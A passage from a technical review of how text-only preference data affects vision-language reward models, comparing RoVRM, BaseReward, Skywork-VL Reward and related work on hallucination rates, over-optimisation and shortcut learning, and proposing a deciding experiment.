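Optimal transport scored highest both times. But after reinforcement learning, random selection was only 0.9 points behind and beat the other three measures, so using a poorly chosen measure can be worse than selecting at random. Optimal transport had a clearer lead on LLaVA-Bench, where it scored 78.3 after reinforcement learning, compared with 75.1 for cosine similarity and 74.2 for random selection.

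After reinforcement learning, using all the data gave the worst rate, 32.2%, which is 7.9 points higher than with a random subset. A random subset has the same average quality as the whole, so this gap is better evidence that too much auxiliary data can harm a scoring model than the 20,000-sample result is. The gap does not show that text was the cause, because the full set also contained many more caption-based samples. With best-of-8 sampling, however, the full set did slightly better than the random subset.

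Selecting the data takes little compute compared with training a model. On eight A800 GPUs, computing gradients took 2.55 hours for the text data and 3.26 hours for the caption-based data. The two warm-up runs took another 2.40 and 2.02 hours on one GPU. Optimal transport needed only 0.55 to 0.75 hours of CPU time per phase. Cosine similarity would need the same gradients, so using optimal transport instead adds almost no compute. Random selection would save more because it needs no gradients.

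### Training in sequence or all at once

Wang and colleagues compared RoVRM's three-phase order with several ways of mixing the data.

| Order of training | Best-of-8 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Text, then captions, then images | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Text and captions together, then images | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Text, then captions and images together | 26.6% | 25.8% |
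| All three together | 31.1% | 38.5% |

Mixing all three kinds of data gave worse results than leaving out the text and captions. The answering model's hallucination rate was 37.1% before any training, and reinforcement learning with the fully mixed reward model did not reduce it. Mixing only two kinds worsened the results much less.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of finding the right ratio between the datasets. But visual pairs were probably not scarce. If the mixture contained the usual 20,000 text samples and 10,000 caption-based ones, the 83,000 visual pairs made up nearly three quarters of it.

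The learning rate is another possible cause. In the sequential runs, it drops after the first step, so the reward model finishes with small adjustments on visual data. The fully mixed run has no such final step. The experiment therefore changes both the order and the learning rate, and a mixed run with a well-chosen learning rate might have done better.

Training on text and visual pairs together can work. Zhang and colleagues trained BaseReward on all 2.8 million pairs, about 80% of them visual, in a single stage, and it reached 82.2% overall on VL-RewardBench.

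This does not refute the RoVRM result, because the experiments tested different things. Zhang and colleagues never trained a sequential version, which might have done better still. They had over 25 times as many visual pairs as Wang and colleagues, used a newer base model and included no separate caption phase. They also reported accuracy on a benchmark that shares sources with their training data, whereas Wang and colleagues counted hallucinations in answers that were either selected by their reward models or written by models trained with them.

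Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test of mixing in *Omni-Reward*. They trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that handles images, video and sound, on different parts of one collection and tested it on human-labelled pairs. On answers about images, with ties allowed, accuracy was 51.9% before training. Training on about 74,000 text pairs raised it to 54.7%, training on about 161,000 pairs about images raised it to 59.6%, and training on the whole collection, which also included pairs about generated images and videos, raised it to 60.2%.

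Adding the other data to the image pairs raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, a negligible difference on a benchmark of 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. Some training pairs, like the test pairs, include a written statement of what the user wants. Removing those training pairs had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 49.8%, below that of the untrained model.

The mixed model also scored 94.2% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, but this is weak evidence about the value of mixing. Jin and colleagues trained the model on RLAIF-V, one of the sources of those pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of the official 749 pairs rounds to 94.2%.

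### Mixing text back into the caption stage

MSRL trains in stages, one after another, but mixes some text-only data back into its caption-based stage to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues tried several ratios of caption-based to text-only examples and measured accuracy on their captioned version of VL-RewardBench.

| Captions : text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No text | 74.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 73.8% |
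| 2 : 1 | 74.2% |
| 4 : 1 | 75.5% |
| 5 : 1 | 75.2% |

They write that leaving out text leads to "clear degradation", but their figures do not support this. The version without text scored higher than the versions with ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, and was 0.9 points behind the best. All the versions scored within 1.7 points of each other, which is within the margin of error for a benchmark of 1,250 pairs.

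The test is also poorly suited to detecting forgetting, because any loss of what the model learned from text would show most clearly on ordinary text preferences, which this benchmark does not contain. The main experiments used five caption-based examples for every text example, so about 19,400 caption-based examples would need roughly 3,900 text examples. That is a small addition, but the evidence for making it is weak.

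### Text data in Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward

Two widely used reward models also include text-only data, mainly so that they can still judge text. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than RoVRM, reverses RoVRM's order by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual pairs first, then adding text pairs in a second stage with a tenth of the learning rate. The text comes from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, and about 30% of the 190,000 pairs in the final dataset have no image.

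The model scored 80.0% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so a reward model can do well on them without learning from text first. But its training data includes RLAIF-V, and the paper reports no version trained without text or with the stages in reverse order. The score therefore doesn't show whether the text helped or the order mattered.

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, combine text, image and video pairs. Their text data includes UltraFeedback, instruction-following pairs from Tulu-3 and four datasets they list under safety, including SHP. They freeze the vision encoder and projector and train only the language model and scoring layer. The resulting model, IXC-2.5-Reward, scored 84.7% on VL-RewardBench's general requests but 62.5% on its hallucination pairs.

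That profile resembles the results of BaseReward's text-only experiments, in which the models judged general requests better than hallucinations. The text data cannot be identified as the cause, because Zang and colleagues also used RLAIF-V and their main experiments do not include a model trained without text. The base model and the frozen projector are equally plausible causes.

Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward both judge text well, averaging 90.1% and 88.6% respectively on RewardBench, a test of text-only preferences. It is less certain whether judging text well requires text-only data. Zhang and colleagues found that adding visual data did not improve BaseReward's judgement of text, but Jin and colleagues found that image pairs alone raised accuracy on text answers from 61.4% to 74.5%, slightly more than text pairs did.

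### Choosing text data in practice

For a reward model with a scoring layer and limited visual data, a reasonable starting point is to train on 20,000 varied text samples whose labels reward truthfulness, then on visual pairs at a much lower learning rate. Random selection is good enough for a first attempt. Once that works, selection by optimal transport is worth trying, with a random subset of the same size as the baseline.

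A developer with millions of visual pairs has less reason to train in stages. Mixing the text and visual data is simpler, but the learning rate needs tuning for the mixture. Comparison with a run without the text will show whether the text adds anything. If the reward model will never judge text-only answers, the text may not be worth including.

Using more text data makes the most sense for a generative reward model trained by reinforcement learning, if the budget allows several written judgements per pair. Even then, developers should track accuracy on hallucination pairs separately, because average accuracy can rise when only the results on general requests improve.

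A short reinforcement learning trial that measures both hallucination rate and coverage is worth running before adopting a new text dataset. Best-of-8 sampling alone would not have revealed the problem with Helpful, and the hallucination rate alone would have made the combined datasets look better than they were.

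## Does text-only data help on unfamiliar data and under optimisation?

The "Ro" in RoVRM stands for "robust", which can mean several things for a reward model. A robust reward model might stay accurate on preference pairs from a source it never trained on, stay useful when a different vision-language model writes the answers, or resist reward over-optimisation, in which training pushes the score up so far that the answers get worse. A reward model can do well on one and badly on another, and none of the main studies covers all three thoroughly.

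| Work | Pairs from other sources | Answering models | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoVRM | No test | Four LLaVA models | PPO, and best-of-n up to 32 |
| MSRL | Standard benchmarks | None | None |
| BaseReward | Standard benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO |
| Shortcut-aware reweighting | Three datasets, each tested on the others | InternVL2-8B | Best-of-n up to 64 |

Standard benchmarks are a weak test of unfamiliar data, because VL-RewardBench shares sources with several popular training sets.

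Over-optimisation happens because a search for high scores also finds the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 50 contains an invented detail but still scores higher than every accurate answer. Among 8 sampled answers, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.98^8, or 15%. Among 64, it is 73%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each time such an answer scores well, training makes similar answers more likely.

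### Reinforcement learning with RoVRM

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train LLaVA models on 50,000 prompts from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of instructions about images. The reward came from either RoVRM or the ordinary reward model, which was trained only on visual pairs. The table gives AMBER hallucination rates in per cent, with coverage in brackets.

| Answering model | Before training | Ordinary reward model | RoVRM |
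|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.1 (50.3) | 29.1 (49.1) | 23.4 (48.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37.2 (50.6) | 23.2 (41.1) | 19.5 (47.7) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 52.8 (61.8) | 34.2 (50.9) | 30.3 (55.0) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 54.4 (62.0) | 34.7 (56.8) | 30.9 (57.2) |

RoVRM gave the lower hallucination rate for all four models, by 3.7 to 5.7 points. Most of these differences are close to the margin of error on their own, but all four favour RoVRM. For the two LLaVA-1.5 models, RoVRM's lead over the ordinary reward model is about as large as with best-of-8 sampling, so the stronger optimisation did not remove it.

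Coverage fell in every case. With RoVRM, it dropped from 50.3% to 48.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a small part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. The ordinary reward model cut coverage by 9.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 10.9 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, while RoVRM cut it by 2.9 and 6.8 points. RoVRM's lead over the ordinary reward model on those two models therefore did not come from naming fewer objects.

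It is fairer to compare against the ordinary reward model than the untrained one, because some of the reduction may come from the training itself. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues ran one round of direct preference optimisation on a model's own captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 41.2% with randomly chosen pairs, and to 39.0% with pairs picked by a scoring layer.

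Two human evaluators also compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers after each kind of training. They preferred the version trained with RoVRM in 69 cases and the other version in 38, with 52 ties. Like the best-of-8 comparison, this one measures helpfulness more than hallucinations.

### The evidence on over-optimisation

Wang and colleagues tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench during training, with three random seeds. With RoVRM, results improved more and training was more stable, which they attribute to less over-optimisation. Over-optimisation would appear as a rising reward score with falling quality, but the curves show benchmark results without the reward scores. The steadier results could also come from a less noisy reward model.

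Their method of choosing a final model also offers little protection against over-optimisation. Every 100 steps they measured the reward on 1,000 validation prompts and kept the version with the highest reward. If the reward keeps rising as quality falls, this rule picks one of the most over-optimised versions. The rule does make the comparison demanding, because it judges each reward model by the answers that model scores highest.

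Best-of-n sampling is a milder test, because picking the best of even 32 answers optimises against the reward model much less than thousands of training steps do. RoVRM beat the ordinary reward model on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench whether it had 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers to choose from.

### Text without captions

RoVRM's full method includes one phase that uses captions and another that uses text-only preference data. Versions that omit one of these phases show what each contributes during reinforcement learning with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

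| Data used before the visual pairs | Hallucination rate | Coverage | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 49.1% | 72.8 |
| Captions only | 35.0% | 44.3% | 73.0 |
| Text only | 28.2% | 47.5% | 76.1 |
| Text, then captions | 23.4% | 48.2% | 78.3 |

Text-only data without captions lowered the hallucination rate by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. The same data had lowered it by 4.1 points with best-of-8 sampling. This result casts the most doubt on the claim that text preferences make a reward model robust against hallucinations, because the data excludes captions, which bring in visual information from a stronger model. Helpfulness still improved by 3.3 points on LLaVA-Bench.

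Training on captions without the text phase led to a higher hallucination rate than using no extra data. This is odd, because captions helped so much when they came after text. The learning rate could explain it, since the caption and image phases use a twentieth of the text phase's rate, and a version that skips the text phase may never train its new scoring layer properly. The result could also be due to chance, since the paper reports multiple seeds for its training curves but not for these hallucination rates.

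Other versions of RoVRM were just as unpredictable. Seven of them, which differed in data, selection method or training order, had hallucination rates between 26.4% and 26.9% with best-of-8 sampling, but between 21.0% and 35.0% after reinforcement learning. The version trained on all the text and caption data also did worse than the ordinary reward model. Either best-of-8 sampling does not reveal weaknesses that matter under optimisation, or results vary a lot between reinforcement learning runs. In both cases, adding text data does not reliably protect against over-optimisation, and the success of the full recipe needs to be replicated.

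### Different answering models

The four models in the first set of results only narrowly test whether RoVRM is useful with other answering models, because they all belong to the LLaVA family. Wang and colleagues built RoVRM on one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the other three are larger or newer. LLaVA-NeXT takes in higher-resolution images and was trained on better instruction data, but nobody has shown that RoVRM works as well on answers from an unrelated model.

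Even within the family, the choice of text and caption samples mattered. A version of RoVRM with randomly selected samples beat the ordinary reward model for three of the four answering models. For the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it gave a hallucination rate of 39.4%, 5.2 percentage points higher than with the ordinary reward model.

A reward model's usefulness also depends on the answers it chooses from. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues compared scoring layers with majority voting, which picks the most common answer. On MathVista and MMMU, two sets of questions that need reasoning about images, voting did better by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On a harder set, where the majority was wrong for 32% of the questions, the scoring layer built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat voting by 10.8 points and the one built on an 8-billion-parameter model by 7.2, although the latter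 is more accurate on VL-RewardBench. Text data may therefore raise a reward model's benchmark accuracy without helping it choose among a particular model's answers.

### BaseReward in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues used BaseReward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt. The prompts cover visual search, charts and reasoning, and all have known answers, which let the team compare BaseReward with a simple rule that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A combined version gives 1 for an exact match and otherwise uses BaseReward's score, scaled to between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid.

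Higher is better in every column of the table. WildVision tests conversation about images, and the paper labels the first benchmark only as "Hallucination".

| Reward | Hallucination | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.1 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Rule | 46.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Rule and BaseReward | 47.5 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

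BaseReward improved the hallucination score by 2.3 points, while the exact-matching rule, which uses no learned preferences, improved it by 3.2. Combining the two worked best. BaseReward was more useful for conversation, where exact matching made the model worse.

The combination limits over-optimisation because no wrong answer can get a higher reward than a right one, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose two answers in a group of four are right, and the wrong ones have BaseReward scores of 2 and −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88 and 0.27. The first wrong answer is above the group's average reward of 0.79, so GRPO makes it more likely. Training could therefore reinforce a fluent hallucination.

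The experiment cannot show whether text-only data helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training using a version of BaseReward trained only on visual data. R1-Reward was trained on visual preferences alone and did slightly worse, but it also differs from BaseReward in design and amount of data. Zhang and colleagues report results after a single pass through the prompts, so the effect of longer training remains open.

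### Best-of-64 sampling without added text

Shortcut-aware reweighting is a useful comparison because it changes how much each visual pair counts without adding text data. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from InternVL2-8B and used reward models to select the best. GPT-4o then graded the selected answers. MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also receives the image.

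| Reward model's training data | Training method | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | – | 3.26 | 73.3 | 43.4 |
| VLFeedback | Ordinary | 3.70 | 80.5 | 49.0 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 3.74 | 84.7 | 50.2 |
| POVID | Ordinary | 3.43 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 3.71 | 73.8 | 47.3 |
| RLHF-V | Ordinary | 3.55 | 73.1 | 39.9 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 3.61 | 79.6 | 44.5 |

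Reweighting raised the POVID model's MMHal-V score from 3.43 to 3.71, matching a model trained in the ordinary way on the much larger VLFeedback dataset. The other two gains on MMHal-V are too small to mean much because the test has only 96 questions. But reweighting improved all nine results, and in two cases it turned a clear loss into a small gain. With ordinary training, selecting answers with the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points compared with no selection, and selecting them with the RLHF-V model lowered the score on MM-Vet (a test of mixed visual skills) by 3.5 points.

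Li and colleagues also plotted quality against the number of answers, n, and found that reweighted models kept improving for longer. They reused the same 64 answers for each n instead of sampling again. For n = 8, they averaged the result over every possible group of 8. The top-scoring answer is in one eighth of those groups and is chosen in each of them. At n = 64 there is only one group, so the end of the curve, where over-optimisation would be most visible, is also the noisiest part.

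These gains are not directly comparable with RoVRM's because the two projects used different models and tests. They show that a reward model can become more robust without text-only data, but Li and colleagues have not yet tested reweighting in reinforcement learning. A developer could use both methods.

### Two hypotheses about shortcuts

Li and colleagues trained on one visual dataset and tested on another. None of the RoVRM, MSRL and BaseReward papers repeats this test or reports Shortcut-Failure Degradation, the drop in accuracy on pairs that a model without the image gets wrong. So nobody has directly measured whether text-only data reduces text-only shortcuts.

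Text-only data might help by teaching the model general standards before it trains on visual data. A reward model that already scores relevant and consistent answers higher ranks many visual pairs correctly from the start. Those pairs then produce small losses and gradients, so training pushes the model less towards learning the quirks of one dataset.

Text-only data could also have the opposite effect. Each text-only pair trains the model to judge from words alone, with no penalty for ignoring a picture. After hundreds of thousands of such pairs, the model might rely on wording even more.

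Whether text-only data helps could depend on the dataset. In POVID, extra detail tends to mark the worse answer. Text preferences often favour detail, so they might counteract that shortcut. In RLHF-V, the longer answer is usually the better one, so text training might strengthen that pattern.

Some results from Zhang and colleagues favour the first hypothesis. They tested models, each trained on a single dataset, on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, whose pairs involve images or video. Four visual datasets from other sources gave accuracies of 61.8% to 72.4%, while all the text-only datasets except SHP gave at least 78.8%. Text preferences carried over to unfamiliar visual pairs better than most visual preferences did. The scores are consistent with a test of 170 pairs, which would make each uncertain by six or seven points, but the gap is larger than that.

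The merging experiments described earlier are also evidence against the idea that text preferences make a model ignore images, since nearly all the merged models needed the image to judge hallucinations well. However, these models were not trained on visual preference data, so they could not have learned its shortcuts.

Evidence for the second hypothesis is less direct. Zou and colleagues found that judges' preference for informative answers grows when the image is missing, as it always is in text-only training. When they changed the mix of pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%. A judge with this bias can look robust on any dataset where the more informative answer is usually correct.

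One of RoVRM's published examples fits this concern. When asked how a film ends, the model trained with the ordinary reward model replied that the ending was not provided. The model trained with RoVRM identified the film as *Titanic* and told the story, which the paper presents as more helpful. But its answer included an invented detail, that the elderly Rose looks at a painting of Jack. In the film, she says she has no picture of him.

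An experiment with answering models shows that text can hinder a model from learning to use images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model on 2,880 prompts with images. In one version, each prompt also contained a caption from which the model could read the answer. Both versions earned nearly the full reward, but when tested with images alone on a task called discovery, the version trained without captions improved by 0.323 and the version trained with them by only 0.120.

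A text-only shortcut in a reward model works like those captions, because the model can reach the right label without using the picture. Captions themselves affect RoVRM less, since its last phase provides the picture without one. The finding does not show that earlier training on text makes a later visual phase less effective.

Accuracy alone doesn't show why the text-trained models do well on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. They may have learned sound general standards for judging answers, or they may just give higher scores to well-written answers, which happens to match the labels on that benchmark.

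### An experiment that would decide

Li and colleagues' datasets and procedure provide most of what a decisive test needs. Researchers would train InternVL2-8B reward models on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V separately, once in the ordinary way and once after training on 20,000 text samples from UltraFeedback. They would leave out captions so that any difference comes from the text-only data.

A control with randomly shuffled labels in the text phase would show whether real preferences help or only the extra training does. A second control is to use the same learning rate for the visual phase in every version, since RoVRM's lower rate could itself limit how much the model learns from shortcuts. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so each version needs several random seeds.

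The first measurement is accuracy on the two datasets that a model did not train on. The second is accuracy on the pairs where shortcuts fail. Shortcut-Failure Degradation normally compares a model with an image-removed twin with the same training. Here, the twin of a text-trained model would also have learned from text, so the models with and without text training would be tested on different sets of hard pairs. It would be better to sort the pairs once, using an image-removed model without a text phase, and use that division for both.

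The third measurement uses Kim and Yoon's pairs of similar photographs, in which swapping one photograph for the other reverses the correct ranking of the answers. It is the share of pairs for which a reward model ranks the answers correctly with both photographs. A model that ignores images would score zero, because it would rank the answers the same way each time.

A low share would still need careful interpretation, because a verdict can fail to follow an image edit either when the judge ignores the image or when it doesn't detect the edit. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) edited images so that a false claim became true and checked whether the judge's verdict followed. To help separate the two explanations, they also tested whether the judge scored a correct explanation of the original image above one with a false visual claim. A judge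 that ignores the image should succeed no more than half the time.

The method separates the two causes by subtraction. Suppose a judge passes the check on the original image in 80% of cases, and its verdict changes for 50% of the edits that reverse the truth and 5% of harmless changes to the image file. Its usual score for visual grounding is only 50 − 5, or 45%, even though it can evidently read the original images. The share of edits it misses is 80 − 45 − 5, or 30%. The calculation assumes that the judge never misreads the original as showing exactly the false value, so it does not hold for yes/no attributes.

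Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges. On the two larger of their four datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In the most extreme case, on a set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim with the original images but had a grounding score of zero. They also warn against using blank images, because the four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the picture was blank but only 57% when it was the wrong picture.

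For the reward models, the matching precaution is to ask the underlying vision-language model about the detail that differs between the two photographs and keep only the pairs where it answers correctly for both. Failures on those pairs would come from poor judgement rather than poor vision. The two hypotheses predict different results for the models with a text phase.

| Measurement | If text displaces shortcuts | If text strengthens reliance on wording |
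|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other datasets | Higher | Higher only where wording predicts the label |
| Accuracy where shortcuts fail | Higher | Lower |
| Both swapped images correct | Higher | Lower |

A mixed result is also possible and perhaps the most likely. Text-only data could replace narrow shortcuts with better general standards without making the model use the image more, which would raise the first two measures but leave the third unchanged. That would fit the BaseReward results, in which text-only training improved general judgement but hardly changed accuracy on hallucination pairs.

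The same reward models could then be used to train several answering models from different families with reinforcement learning. Plotting the reward and a human count of hallucinations against how far each answering model has moved from its starting point would show when the reward starts to rise without hallucinations falling, and whether text-only data delays that point.
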